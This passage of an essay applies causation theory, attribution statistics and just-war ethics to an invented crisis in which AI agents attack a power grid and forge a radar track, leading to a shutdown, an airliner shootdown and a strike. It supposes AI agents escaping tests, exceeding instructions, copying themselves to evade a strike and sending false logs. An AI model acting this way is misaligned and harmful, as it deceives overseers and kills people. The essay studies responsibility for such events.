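Under the NESS test, a factor is a cause if it is a "necessary element of a sufficient set". The legal scholars Hart and Honoré first described the test, and Richard Wright developed it in much more detail. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, breaks it into three conditions: the factor and the outcome both occurred, the factor belongs to a set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome, and the set would not be sufficient without the factor.

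For the patient, one such set contains the shutdown and her dependence on a ventilator without a battery, which together guarantee her death. If the shutdown is removed from the set, her dependence on the ventilator is not enough to kill her, so the shutdown is a cause. The same reasoning makes the agents' command a cause. Beckers gives the parallel case of two snipers whose bullets pierce a man's heart at the same instant. Neither could have prevented the death by holding fire, but both are clearly responsible for it.

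In the neighbour's case, the result depends on what counts as "sufficient". The ten o'clock command and his dependence on the ventilator also look like a sufficient set, which would make the command a cause of his death even though he was already dead. For a similar case, in which a woman drinks poisoned tea and is shot before the poison works, Wright adds the condition that she must be alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern replies that this condition does not make the set any more sufficient. With the command set and no battery, the neighbour is dead soon after ten whether or not he was alive at ten. It is also unclear where to stop adding conditions, since we could also require that no nurse arrived with a hand pump.

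Beckers supplies the missing definition, under which a set is sufficient if it guarantees the outcome whatever happens to the other variables in the model. He also requires investigators to trace causation link by link. The command never stopped a running ventilator, so no unbroken chain links it to the neighbour's death. But if officials had left the neighbour's power on and the command had killed him at ten, this version would wrongly count their restraint as a cause, because it left the ventilator running for the command to stop. Beckers calls the equivalent verdict on an assassin who holds fire absurd, since firing would also have killed the victim. He therefore also requires that the alternative act not lead to the same outcome along the same chain or part of it. Cutting the power would have done so, so the officials' restraint no longer counts as a cause.

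### Holding other facts fixed

Halpern and Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, start from a model. Each event is a variable with the value 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and equations describe how some variables depend on others. For the neighbour, let S be the shutdown at nine and C the agents' command for ten. The equations are:

- SV = S (the shutdown stops the ventilator);
- CV = 1 if C = 1 and SV = 0 (the command stops a ventilator that is still running);
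- D = 1 if SV = 1 or CV = 1 (he dies).

In fact S, C, SV and D were all 1, and CV was 0.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the current version of the definition. The candidate cause and the outcome must both have happened. Changing the candidate must change the outcome when some set of other variables stays fixed at their actual values. The set can be empty, which gives the but-for test. The candidate must also contain nothing superfluous, so dropping a match and sneezing does not count as the cause of a fire.

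The command did not in fact stop the neighbour's ventilator, so investigators may hold CV at 0 and ask what would have happened without the shutdown. He would have lived, so the shutdown is a cause. No choice of fixed facts makes the command a cause, because the shutdown still kills him when the command is removed. Holding CV at 0 means imagining that the command ran at ten and the ventilator somehow kept working, which is strange, but it isolates the route by which he actually died.

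In the patient's case, under the 2015 definition, the command and the shutdown are a cause only as a pair, and each is "part of a cause". Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each is a cause in its own right, because investigators can test it with the other factor set to a value it did not have. Halpern sees some merit in both verdicts and says that parts of causes often correspond to what people ordinarily call causes. If investigators add variables to the model that record whether the command, the shutdown or both stopped the ventilator, the command and the shutdown each become a full cause under the 2015 definition as well.

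Beckers argues that this definition still counts too many things as causes. His example involves a loaded gun, but it can be adapted to missile batteries. Suppose the agents unlock the launchers of one battery, but its crew does not press the fire button. A second battery, which the agents never touched, shoots the airliner down because the first crew did not press the button. Under the 2015 definition, the unlocking is part of a cause, because if the launchers had been locked and the first crew had pressed the button to no effect, the second crew would have held fire and the passengers would have lived. Beckers thinks the unlocking caused nothing, as his own version of NESS implies, and he seems right about this case.

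The definitions also affect who gets credit for lives saved. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. The older versions count the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival, while the 2015 version counts it only as part of a cause, together with the absence of poison. Suppose officials black out a town that the agents never attacked, and everyone survives. If the officials claimed to have saved the town, their claim would be much like the bodyguard's claiming to have saved the drinker.

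### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Under all these tests, a factor either is a cause or is not. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern add a *degree of responsibility*, which is 1/(k + 1) for a cause and 0 for anything else. Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor by the but-for test. In an election won 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote decides the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

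For the patient, k is 1 because taking away either the shutdown or the agents' command makes the other decisive, so each has a degree of 1/2. For the airliner, k is 0 because the forged track and the launch order are both already decisive, so each has a degree of 1.

The airliner's two degrees add up to 2, so they cannot be shares of a whole. If a newspaper reported the patient's 1/2 as "the AI was 50% responsible", the figure would look right only because the two halves happen to add up to one. Halpern calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions alternatives, such as halving the degree with each further change. The measure also ignores the size of each contribution. If one voter controls 1,000 votes that he may split and another controls a single vote, and both back the winner, the second still has a degree of 1/2.

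The neighbour's case shows another weakness. The agents' command has a degree of 0, but the shutdown's degree is 1 if investigators may imagine the command running without effect, and 1/2 if they rule that out as unrealistic. They could not choose between these two values by gathering more evidence about the morning.

The accounts so far assume that everyone knows the facts. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the average of their degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that exactly one of them has live bullets but not which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the missile crew thought there was a 5% chance that its target was an airliner,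 its degree of blame for the passengers' deaths would be 0.05. If the crew ought to have called civilian controllers, and the call would have raised that chance to 60%, the figure would be 0.6. The measure leaves out intentions and the alternatives open to the crew, and Chockler and Halpern accept that a moral judgement needs both.

Beckers designed his definition to apply to AI systems as well. The agent must have caused the outcome and must have believed that it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. It could believe this because another action would have made the outcome less likely, or because another action would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it. Without the second alternative, two assassins who were each certain that the other would shoot would both escape responsibility.

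Suppose the official who cuts the neighbour's power is 90% sure that the agents would otherwise kill the neighbour at ten. Cutting the power raises the chance of the neighbour's death from 0.9 to 1, a difference of 0.1. It raises the chance that the official's choice causes the death from 0 to 1. Beckers' degree of responsibility is the first difference plus α times the second, where α is the weight given to being the one who causes the death. The official's degree is therefore 0.1 if α is 0 and 0.6 if α is 0.5. Beckers does not set a value for α, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle it. He also treats responsibility as weaker than blame, and blame would depend on the other lives at stake.

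His definition assumes that an AI system controls its actions whenever its program runs correctly. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, also accept that a system can be causally responsible, and suggest the NESS test for deciding when it is. But they hold that it cannot be morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act differently. They distinguish causal responsibility from the duties of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility, and illustrate these distinctions with an invented fatal collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one. They ask only whether something was *a* cause, not how large a cause it was. That could be enough for many inquiries, but a compensation fund that splits its costs between a developer and a state would also need a measure of how much each contributed.

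### Why the fractions exceed 100%

When a disease has several causes, epidemiologists usually measure the contribution of each by its *attributable fraction*, the share of cases that would be absent if that factor had never existed. In the airliner case, removing either the forged track or the launch order would have prevented all 60 deaths, so each accounts for 100% of them. The total is 200% because every death required both factors and is counted in full for each. The patient's case has the opposite problem, because removing either factor alone would not have prevented the death. Each therefore accounts for 0%, even though removing both would have prevented it.

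Fractions for several exposures can add up to more than 100%, which is a known problem. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* offers a remedy: it gives weights to combinations of causes, and these weights add up to exactly 100%. This approach would attribute all 60 airliner deaths to the combination of track and launch order. That is accurate, but a fund could not use it to work out how much the developer should pay.

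Other totals fail to add up because cases are miscounted. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two exposures, in which no worker has both. Its formula attributes 16.7% of cases to one and 37.5% to the other, which together exceed the roughly 44% that removing both would prevent. The total is too high because, for each exposure, the formula treats everyone without it as unexposed, including people with the other. Counting the preventable cases directly gives about 11% and 33%, which do add up to 44%. The airliner's 200% remains even with correct counting.

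One way to get fractions that add up is to remove the factors one after another. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) defines a factor's sequential fraction as the additional share of cases prevented by removing it, given the factors already removed. For the airliner, whichever factor is removed first gets 100% and the other gets 0%. Averaging over both orders gives 50% each. The paper applies this averaging to ten risk factors for stroke, which have 3,628,800 possible orders, so it uses a random sample of them. It also allows for one factor's effect on another, such as a better diet lowering blood pressure. Such effects matter in the invented crisis too, because removing the attack would remove the reason for the shutdown.

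### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, uses the same kind of average to divide the result of a joint effort. Factors arrive one at a time, and each gets whatever its arrival adds to the total. Its share is the average of these additions over every order of arrival. With two factors there are only two orders:

attack's share = ½ × (deaths with the attack alone − deaths with neither) + ½ × (deaths with both − deaths with the response alone)

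The response's share swaps the two roles. In every row below, there are no deaths with neither.

| Deaths to divide | Attack alone | Response alone | Both | Attack's share | Response's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 0 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Shutdown, if it kills only when there is an attack | 0 | 0 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Shutdown, if it is lethal by itself | 0 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
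| Whole crisis | 500 | 0 | 220 | 360 | −140 |

The two rows for the shutdown describe the same power cut and the same 120 deaths, but they define "the response alone" differently. If the response is a policy of cutting the power when AI agents attack, then without an attack nobody cuts the power and nobody dies. If the response is the five-day power cut itself, it would kill the same 120 people even without an attack. Both definitions fit what the officials did, and the choice between them moves 60 deaths from one column to the other.

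Averaging over orders is also only one possible rule. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, use a single fixed order. In a crisis the natural order is the order of events, with the attack first. The attack alone causes none of the 120 shutdown deaths, so this rule assigns all of them to the response, even if the shutdown kills only when there is an attack. Using the order of events has the advantage of following what happened, but it always puts the response second and so assigns it every death that needed both causes.

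For the whole crisis, the attack adds 500 deaths if it is counted first and 220 if it is counted after the response, an average of 360. The response adds none if it is counted first, because there is no attack to respond to. If it is counted second, it lowers the toll from 500 to 220, a change of −280, so its average is −140. The two shares add up to the 220 people who died. As percentages of that toll they are 164% and −64%, which a news report would probably need to explain.

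These figures depend on the same choice. If the shutdown and the data centre strike count as lethal by themselves, and the crew fires only when it sees a forged track, the response alone would kill 130. The shares then become 295 and −75.

### What a negative share hides

A share of −140 means that the response lowered the toll, even though it also killed 190 people. A response that saved 280 people and killed none would have the same share, so the share alone cannot show whether a response killed anyone.

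The single figure also offsets bad decisions with good ones. Suppose that shooting down the airliner protected nobody, which is likely because the threat was forged. Treat the shot as a separate factor from the shutdown and the strike, and suppose that it would have killed the same 60 people without those other measures. Three factors can arrive in six orders. The attack's share is still 360, but the shot now has a share of +30 and the rest of the response has a share of −170. In the two-factor calculation, the lives saved by the shutdown offset the deaths on the airliner. The passengers' families should not have to accept that as an answer to whether the crew should have fired.

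Families of the shutdown's victims might accept that officials had to cut the power and still object to how they did it. If generators at clinics would have saved 100 of the 120 victims, the shutdown led to 100 more deaths than a better one would have, even though the response as a whole saved 280 lives compared with doing nothing. The Shapley calculation above includes only the comparison with doing nothing.

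### The baseline

Each of these figures compares the crisis with some other course of events, and someone has to choose which. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, makes this point about deaths from obesity. The fraction's meaning depends on which intervention is supposed to remove the risk, and neither better data nor better statistical models can settle that choice. "Without the shutdown" could also mean several things: that officials did nothing, isolated a few data centres, or cut the power after delivering generators.

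Conventional statistics can hide the choice. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* (March 2026) criticises the Global Burden of Disease study for assigning each loss of health to a single "proximal" cause. That practice suggests that removing a cause would prevent exactly the losses listed under it. A table that listed 120 deaths under "shutdown" would suggest that leaving the power on would have saved 120 people. In the invented case, leaving it on might have let the agents kill far more.

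The options open to each party matter too. Halpern discusses two factories that discharge 15 and 13 units of waste into a river where 14 units are enough to cause injury. The second factory's waste is not a cause of the injury if the first factory's only options were 15 units or nothing, but it is a cause if the first could have discharged 4 units. For a shutdown, investigators would have to find out whether the grid operator could have cut power district by district or only to the whole region at once.

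That is a question of fact that an engineer could answer. Server logs might show whether the agents had set a command for ten o'clock, and the crew's earlier decisions might suggest whether it would have fired without the forged track. The figure of 500 is also an estimate of what would have happened, though a much less certain one. If the response alone kills nobody, every 100 deaths added to that estimate move 50 from the response's share to the attack's, and the response's share becomes positive if the estimate falls below 220. Better evidence about the agents' plans could narrow disagreement over the estimate.

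Evidence cannot show whether to treat the shutdown as a policy or as an act, whether to average over the possible orders or follow the order of events, or how much weight α should have. Two investigators could agree on every event of the five days, yet one could attribute 60 of the shutdown deaths to the attack and the other none. Anyone who publishes a percentage therefore needs to state the baseline and the sharing rule with it. An inquiry could also publish its estimates of the deaths with neither factor, with the attack alone, with the response alone and with both. Readers who preferred another rule could then calculate the shares themselves.

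## Who is morally responsible for deaths the responders cause

Suppose two investigators agree on a baseline and a sharing rule, and attribute 60 of the 120 shutdown deaths to the response. They still don't know whether anyone did wrong. The figure would be the same whether officials had checked every clinic for a generator before cutting the power or had never thought to ask. Moral responsibility also depends on what people knew, what else they could have done and what they owed to those they put at risk.

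Philosophers of war have long debated a similar question about who is morally responsible when a defender's response to an aggressor kills people who had no part in the fight. Some hold that the aggressor is responsible, others that the defender is, and others that both can be fully responsible. Writers on AI have added that nobody may be responsible for some deaths.

### The party that started it

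The argument for holding the starter responsible is that the attack leaves responders without a harmless option. Before the attack in the invented case, officials could leave the power on without endangering anyone. Once the attack began, people would die whatever the officials did. It seems unfair to blame them for taking the least deadly course. Blaming responders would also help attackers, who could put bystanders in the way of any response and leave the defender to take the blame for killing them.

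Defenders of Israel's war in Gaza have recently put this view in strong terms. In *Moral Responsibility for the Scarcity of Healthcare in Gaza*, the Oxford philosopher McMahan quotes and disagrees with several of them. Avraham Steinberg argues that Hamas bears the primary responsibility for the shortage of health care because it began the conflict. Daniel Statman argues that countries need not consider the harm to enemy civilians that results from the enemy's use of human shields. Whether either is right about Gaza depends partly on disputed facts about that war, but the principle is general.

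McMahan accepts only a narrow version of this view. He thinks whoever committed the original wrong bears all the responsibility in one clear case, and perhaps in no other, when that wrong morally obliges the other side to harm innocent people. Suppose the Allies could prevent the conquest of Europe only by destroying a Nazi military target, which would unavoidably kill civilians nearby. If the Allies were morally required to act, the Nazis alone were responsible for those deaths. Mere permission to act would not be enough, presumably because defenders who may hold back are choosing to act.

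On this view, if stopping the agents was so urgent that officials had to cut the power, the starter alone is responsible for the deaths that any shutdown would have caused. But if officials had time to deliver generators to clinics, and these would have saved 100 of the 120 patients, they had no obligation to cut the power without delivering them. The starter alone would then be responsible for 20 deaths, and would share responsibility for the other 100 with the officials.

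The response must also be something the starter could expect. *International Rescue and Mediated Consequences* (2012) describes a man who flicks a lit cigarette from his car, and a gust of wind carries the fire to nearby houses. Later he shoves his brother to the floor, and at that moment a tree crashes through the roof and kills the brother. The man is responsible for the fire damage but not, in the same way, for the death, because gusts of wind are common and the falling tree was a freak event. Someone who attacks a power grid can expect a shutdown about as much as the man could expect wind. It would be much harder to predict that a police chief would use the confusion to shoot a rival.

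Responders may have helped create the emergency. In *Defensive Wars and the Reprisal Dilemma*, Bazargan (2014) criticizes traditional accounts of just war for looking only at the moment of crisis and so missing cases in which a state was partly responsible for the conditions that made force necessary. A government that heard the RAND players' warnings about the lack of a response plan and still bought no generators could hardly blame the attacker alone for its lack of a better option.

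### What the responders choose to do

The opposing view starts from the victims' right not to be killed. A patient on a ventilator does not lose that right because AI agents attacked the grid. In *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, McMahan begins with a moral presumption against any act that would harm someone, which only a justification can overcome. Replying to the philosopher Simon Lucas in *Israel's War Against Gazans*, McMahan (2025) denies that a child's right not to be killed weakens because other members of her nation have committed terrorism. The residents of a city that AI agents attack have even less connection to those agents than the child has to the terrorists.

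McMahan imagines a murderer who hides among 50 innocent bystanders. A third party can save his intended victim only by throwing a grenade that would kill the murderer and most or all of the bystanders. She may not throw it, because 50 deaths are far too many to save one person. If she threw it anyway, the murderer would share responsibility for the bystanders' deaths, but that doesn't affect whether she was allowed to throw it. So even if the starter is responsible for every death in the shutdown, officials have to show that they were allowed to cut the power.

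*Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) sets out the two tests that writers on war usually apply. An act in war is disproportionate if the harm it does, especially to civilians, is excessive relative to its military benefits. It is unnecessary if a less harmful act could have achieved the same benefits. A response can pass both tests as a whole even if one act within it fails them. In the invented case, the response lowered the death toll overall, but the shot at the airliner protected nobody.

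The shutdown prevented at most 470 deaths and caused 120, a ratio of just under four to one. In the draft paper *Causation, Culpability and Liability*, the legal philosopher Tadros describes the ban on killing as so stringent that the harm averted must be "much more significant" than the harm caused. People could reasonably disagree about whether four to one is enough. Vallentyne (2022) takes a stricter view in *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion*. He thinks harming innocent bystanders is almost always prohibited, and therefore doubts that targeted killing by a state is permissible in practice. Germany's constitutional court was similarly strict in 2006 about shooting down hijacked airliners. This stricter view is hardest to accept if the agents would soon have killed the same patients anyway.

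Lucas objects to McMahan's claims about what would have happened if Israel had acted differently. McMahan replies that nobody can judge an act necessary or proportionate without such claims, either before or after it. The officials' defence therefore depends on the estimate that 500 people would have died without a response, however uncertain it is. Critics who think that isolating two data centres would have been enough also need to estimate how many people would have died in that case.

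Proportionality also depends on who the victims are. Philosophers call a person *liable* to harm if harming her to avert a threat would not wrong her. Tadros's *Duty and Liability* lists McMahan's four conditions for being liable to be killed: the threat would wrongfully harm someone, the person is responsible for creating it, and killing her is necessary and proportionate. A night-shift cleaner at the data centre plainly does not meet the second condition. A technician who kept the servers running is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* explains that philosophers disagree over how much liability depends on a person's choices and knowledge and how much on having caused the threat.

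Their standard example is a careful driver who, through no fault of her own, is about to hit a pedestrian. McMahan thinks she is liable to be killed because she chose an activity that carries a small risk to others. Tadros thinks she is liable only to a lesser harm, and that killing her would need further justification. The technician took no such risk unless he had reason to think the servers were dangerous. On either account he was probably not liable, so the officers who ordered the strike have to count him as a bystander.

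The shutdown also affects millions of people who survive it. Tadros considers a bystander who could stop a hit man while suffering only minor harm herself. In what he calls his most controversial claim, he argues that she has a duty to stop him and that, under some conditions, the intended victim does not wrong her by forcing her to do so. By the same reasoning, residents who lost only their lights and telephones for five days would have no complaint against the officials. But few people think anyone has a duty to die for strangers, so the shutdown order wrongs the patients it kills.

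Responders may also be responsible for killings they provoke. Bazargan (2012), in *Proportionality, Territorial Occupation, and Enabled Terrorism*, asks how an invading army should count civilians whom insurgents kill in reaction to the invasion. If the army ignored these deaths because other people chose to cause them, it would have to prefer a plan that led others to kill a million people over one in which it killed one person itself. McMahan has defended counting such deaths in full, but Bazargan suspects that virtually every war would then be wrong, even those with just causes. Thomas Hurka, another philosopher of war, would count them but give them less weight.

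Bazargan thinks the weight depends on the army's role. An army that governs a territory owes the people there basic protection, so it cannot discount deaths it was supposed to prevent. A government already owes its own citizens that protection, so if the data centre strike could lead surviving agents to crash more trains, officials would have to count those deaths in full before ordering it. The case for a discount is also weak here because it depends on another responsible person having chosen the harm, and the agents may not be responsible for anything.

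### Responsibility without a fixed total

Holding the starter responsible doesn't rule out holding the responders responsible too, unless there is a fixed amount of responsibility to divide between them. McMahan denies that there is. In one of his examples, A hates V. B knows this and lures V to A, who attacks V. B shares responsibility for V's injuries, but A is no less responsible than if he had found V himself. If B instead pressures A into an attack that A would not otherwise have made, the pressure reduces A's responsibility.

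The missile crew is more like someone acting under pressure. The crew did not want to hurt the passengers and fired only because of the forged track, so the forgery reduces its responsibility. The forgery does not reduce the responsibility of a commander who had earlier refused to pay for a second way of checking tracks. The commander and the developer of the agents could each bear heavy responsibility for all 60 deaths, just as two causes can each have a degree of responsibility of 1.

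If responsibility is not a fixed sum, pointing to someone else's fault does not excuse the speaker unless that fault also put the speaker under pressure or kept him ignorant. Bo's essay on autonomous weapons, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on such excuses for air strikes that kill civilians. The officer who estimates casualties can feel that the commander forced an unrealistic figure on him, the commander can believe that he relied on good information, and everyone can blame the intelligence.

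Compensation is a fixed sum, however, so the people running a compensation fund would still have to decide who pays what. Officials could also blame so many people that no one felt much pressure to change. Porter and colleagues call this the problem of "many hands", in which so many people influence an AI system that it is extremely hard to trace responsibility fairly to any one of them.

### When the starter is a machine

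The case for blaming the starter depends on the starter being capable of moral responsibility. Like Porter and colleagues, most philosophers deny that AI systems are moral agents, some on the grounds that such systems lack consciousness or understanding. If these philosophers are right, the AI agents' attack is morally more like a flood than an invasion. It may still have left the officials with no harmless option, which would reduce their responsibility, but the AI agents could not be held responsible instead.

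Responsibility may instead lie with the people who made or ran the system. Porter and colleagues treat institutions as moral agents, so on their view a company can be responsible as well as its employees. But a company is not responsible merely because its product cannot be. Kaplan, in *Nonviolent Protesters and Provocations to Violence*, defines a provocateur as someone who knowingly imposes an unjustified risk of a violent response. Protesters who expect violence against them are not provocateurs if the risk is justified. A developer that had watched its agents break out of tests and released them without better safeguards would come close to meeting Kaplan's definition.

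A developer that never considered what its agents might do to a power grid would be at fault in another way. Devitt (2022) describes negligence as failing to consider probable harmful consequences, and recklessness as foreseeing a harm and doing nothing to prevent it. The business that deploys the agents, like the mid-sized firm whose agent sent it false logs, may know much less than the developer.

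The remaining case is a developer that tested carefully and could not have predicted the attack. Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can know and control what it does. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither could predict. Neither then has the control that responsibility requires, and the machine cannot be responsible either.

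Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine, and concluded that none of them could fairly be held responsible for the deaths such a weapon caused. Since he thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for the killing, he opposed using these weapons. In *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), John Danaher argued that the bereaved may want to see someone punished when no human deserves it and punishing a robot makes no sense. He warned that the public might then settle on a scapegoat.

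These writers were mostly thinking of machines that kill people directly. Response deaths always involve a person who fired a weapon or cut the power, so there is a gap in responsibility only if that person has a good justification or excuse and no one behind the machine was at fault.

Whether a developer could have foreseen the attack depends on how precisely we describe it. Probably nobody could have predicted that the agents would forge the track of one particular airliner. But by late 2026 every large developer knew that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, and executives were privately planning for a catastrophe. A developer that released a similar system then could not say that this kind of event was unimaginable. Much like Bazargan's invading army, it would also have to decide whether to count deaths that responders might cause. If it left them out, its estimate for the invented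 crisis would be 30 deaths instead of 220.

### Replies to the responsibility gap

Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), argues that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and can be responsible because they are in command. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can take in new kinds of machine. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), accepts for the sake of argument that gaps might occur, but finds it unclear when they would and argues against the main reasons for worrying about them, including Sparrow's claim about just war.

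The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller compares the gap with one that already exists. A soldier who attacks a vehicle because he sincerely but wrongly believes it is an enemy tank does not commit a war crime. Heller thinks a gap created by autonomous weapons is a concern only if it is larger than this one. Bo agrees that the existing gap is real but denies that it is inevitable. She asks whether armies use the word "mistake" too readily for failures that come from the way they select targets.

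Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, further argues that any accountability gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. A naval captain answers for a negligent collision that happens while she is asleep, because her job includes building a crew that can act responsibly without her. Filler also thinks that commanders must not use a system whose behaviour they cannot reliably understand where they plan to use it. By this reasoning, if the developer knew that its agents were unpredictable, that is a reason to blame it for releasing them, which is the opposite of Matthias's conclusion.

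Filler's argument, like Himmelreich's, is most convincing for a weapon that a commander chose to use, but the officials in the invented case never deployed the agents that attacked them. The argument can extend to the developer, which chose to release the agents, though it is weaker if the developer had good but misleading evidence that they were safe. If the air force had also taken every reasonable precaution, 60 people could die on the airliner without anyone being at fault.

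Königs may be right that such a gap is tolerable in itself, since people already live with fatal accidents that are nobody's fault. The greater danger seems to be scapegoating, which Danaher warns about. An air-defence officer is an easy target for public anger because she can be identified and she gave the order.

### An officer with forty seconds

Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the idea of the *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. She argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology at their expense. Devitt worries that armies may likewise put good soldiers into "untenable decision-making environments" and punish them afterwards.

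The officer who orders the shot at the airliner has 40 seconds to decide. Her screen shows an aircraft diving towards the city, but the agents have forged the only radar track she can see. According to Devitt, a person is blameworthy only if she understood the situation, was able to take the right action, and made the decision freely.

No missile leaves without the officer's order, but she has no control over the picture on her screen. Porter and colleagues say that a duty should be achievable in practice, and consider it unrealistic to expect a human to take over a self-driving car instantly. It is equally unrealistic for an air force to expect an officer to recognise a perfect forgery in 40 seconds.

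The officer's ignorance is a strong excuse, but it can fail. Devitt holds that a misinformed person is not to blame unless she prevented herself from being properly informed. An officer who had switched off the civilian air traffic channel because it was distracting would lose the excuse. Filler is more demanding and compares trusting an algorithm without questioning it to ordering fire on an unverified report. That standard is fair for a planner with a day to choose a target, but the officer can meet it only if she has someone to ask and time to hear the answer.

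Time pressure excuses a responder only for checks she could not have made. If she had time for a 20-second call to civilian controllers but fired after five seconds without calling, the deadline does not explain the omission. If the call takes two minutes, the fault may lie with whoever designed a procedure the crew could not complete in time. Filler argues that as decisions become too fast for people to intervene, responsibility moves to those who write the rules of engagement and authorise the system.

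Duress requires that someone force a person to act, so it covers less than it may first seem to. An officer who fires because she thinks thousands are about to die is not under duress, because she is acting on what she takes to be a good reason. Duress would apply if a superior threatened her with prison for hesitating, or if the agents blackmailed an official into leaving the power on. How much it excuses would depend on how serious the threat was and how many lives were at stake.

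Devitt reports that Neta Crawford, who writes about civilian deaths in war, distinguishes genuine accidents from deaths that an institution's rules and training regularly produce, and both from deaths that commanders foresee and accept when they order an attack. The airliner deaths would belong in the second group if the air force had habitually relied on one radar feed and a 40-second deadline, though investigators might be inclined to call them an accident.

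Not every operator is a moral crumple zone. An officer who ignored a working second radar had real power to prevent the deaths, so blaming her would not be scapegoating.

### Justified, excused, and still in debt

A killing is *justified* if the killer was right to do it, all things considered, and *excused* if it was wrong but the killer is not to blame. *International Rescue and Mediated Consequences* discusses rebels who know that their uprising will lead a foreign dictator to kill many of his own citizens. It argues that calling the rebels merely excused would imply that they had no right to defend themselves. The difference also matters for future crises, because other officials can copy a shutdown that was justified but should try to prevent a repeat of one that was only excused.

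The airliner case could go under either heading. Tadros uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between what is wrong given all the facts and what is wrong given the evidence. Shooting down the airliner was wrong given the facts, because the 60 people aboard threatened nobody, but it may have been what a careful officer would do when faced with a perfect forgery. The officer deserves no blame in either case, but the air force should still treat the deaths as a failure.

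Tadros argues that people who are not liable to harm keep their rights, so an act that kills them can be permissible and still wrong them. He also connects liability with the duty to compensate. The families of the 120 patients would therefore have a claim to compensation even if cutting the power was right, though the officials need not pay it themselves. Like the driver who hits someone through no fault of her own, a developer that released its agents carefully and profited from doing so might fairly have to pay without deserving blame. If nobody at the developer had taken an unreasonable risk, taxpayers might share the cost, since the shutdown protected them.

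The families are also entitled to an explanation. Filler warns against confusing a record of how a decision came about with a person who answers for it. Server logs can show when the power went off and which warnings officials received, but an official still has to tell the families why she rejected the alternatives. Following Michael Walzer, Filler also thinks that even someone who was right to use force bears some moral burden afterwards.

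Doing nothing would not spare her that burden. Filler argues that a commander who avoids a less proven weapon, and so accepts civilian deaths it could have prevented, does not stay innocent. An official is in much the same position if she leaves the power on to protect her own record while the agents kill people whom a shutdown would have saved.

### Three sets of deaths

The table applies the four views to the invented case. The assumptions are that officials had a duty to cut the power but could have saved 100 patients with generators, that the crew could not have detected the forgery, and that there was also a duty to carry out the strike. The developer is listed wherever it would be morally responsible if it was at fault.

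| Deaths | The starter answers for what it forces on others | Responders answer for avoidable harm | Both can answer in full | Nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown (120) | Developer, for at least 20 | Officials, for 100 | Developer for 120, officials for 100 | 20, if the developer was not at fault |
| Airliner (60) | Developer | Commanders, if they could have provided a second check | Developer and commanders, for 60 each | 60, if neither was at fault |
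| Strike (10) | Developer | Nobody, if there was no safer way | Developer alone, unless there was a safer way | 10, if the developer was not at fault |

The views disagree least about the 100 patients whom generators would have saved. The attack did not force officials to leave the clinics without power, so the officials are responsible for those deaths whether or not the developer is too. The views disagree more about the 20 unavoidable deaths. A strict opponent of harming bystanders would blame the officials even for these, while McMahan would hold only the developer responsible, if the developer had acted wrongly.

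In the airliner case, moral responsibility depends most on the facts about precautions. If a second radar was available and commanders had declined to connect it, they are responsible for all 60 deaths. If no available equipment could have exposed the forgery, the commanders are not responsible, and nobody is responsible if the developer was careful.

The officers who ordered the strike are the hardest to excuse, because nobody had deceived them about the target. They would have to argue that the strike was justified, which depends on details such as whether they could have warned the staff. Ten minutes' notice might have let everyone leave, but it might also have let the agents copy themselves to another building. The power was already off, so the agents would have been running on backup generators. If the fuel was due to run out within the hour and the agents could do little harm before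 then, the strike was unnecessary and the officers are responsible for all 10 deaths, whatever the developer did.

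## How the law treats a human act that follows the first cause

*R v Pagett* (Court of Appeal, 1983) remains the leading English case on deaths that responders cause during an attack. On 12 June 1980, two police officers on a dark staircase in Birmingham fatally shot 16-year-old Gail Kinchen, whom David Pagett was holding in front of him. A jury convicted Pagett of her manslaughter.

Gail was six months pregnant by Pagett and had left him. He shot her stepfather in the leg with a shotgun, abducted her mother and then Gail, and took Gail to his flat. When armed police surrounded the building, he came out behind her and followed two officers as they retreated up the unlit stairs. He fired, and they fired back instinctively, without taking particular aim. They could not see that he was using her as a shield. Three bullets hit her and none hit him. The jury acquitted Pagett of murder, and the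 judge sentenced him to 12 years.

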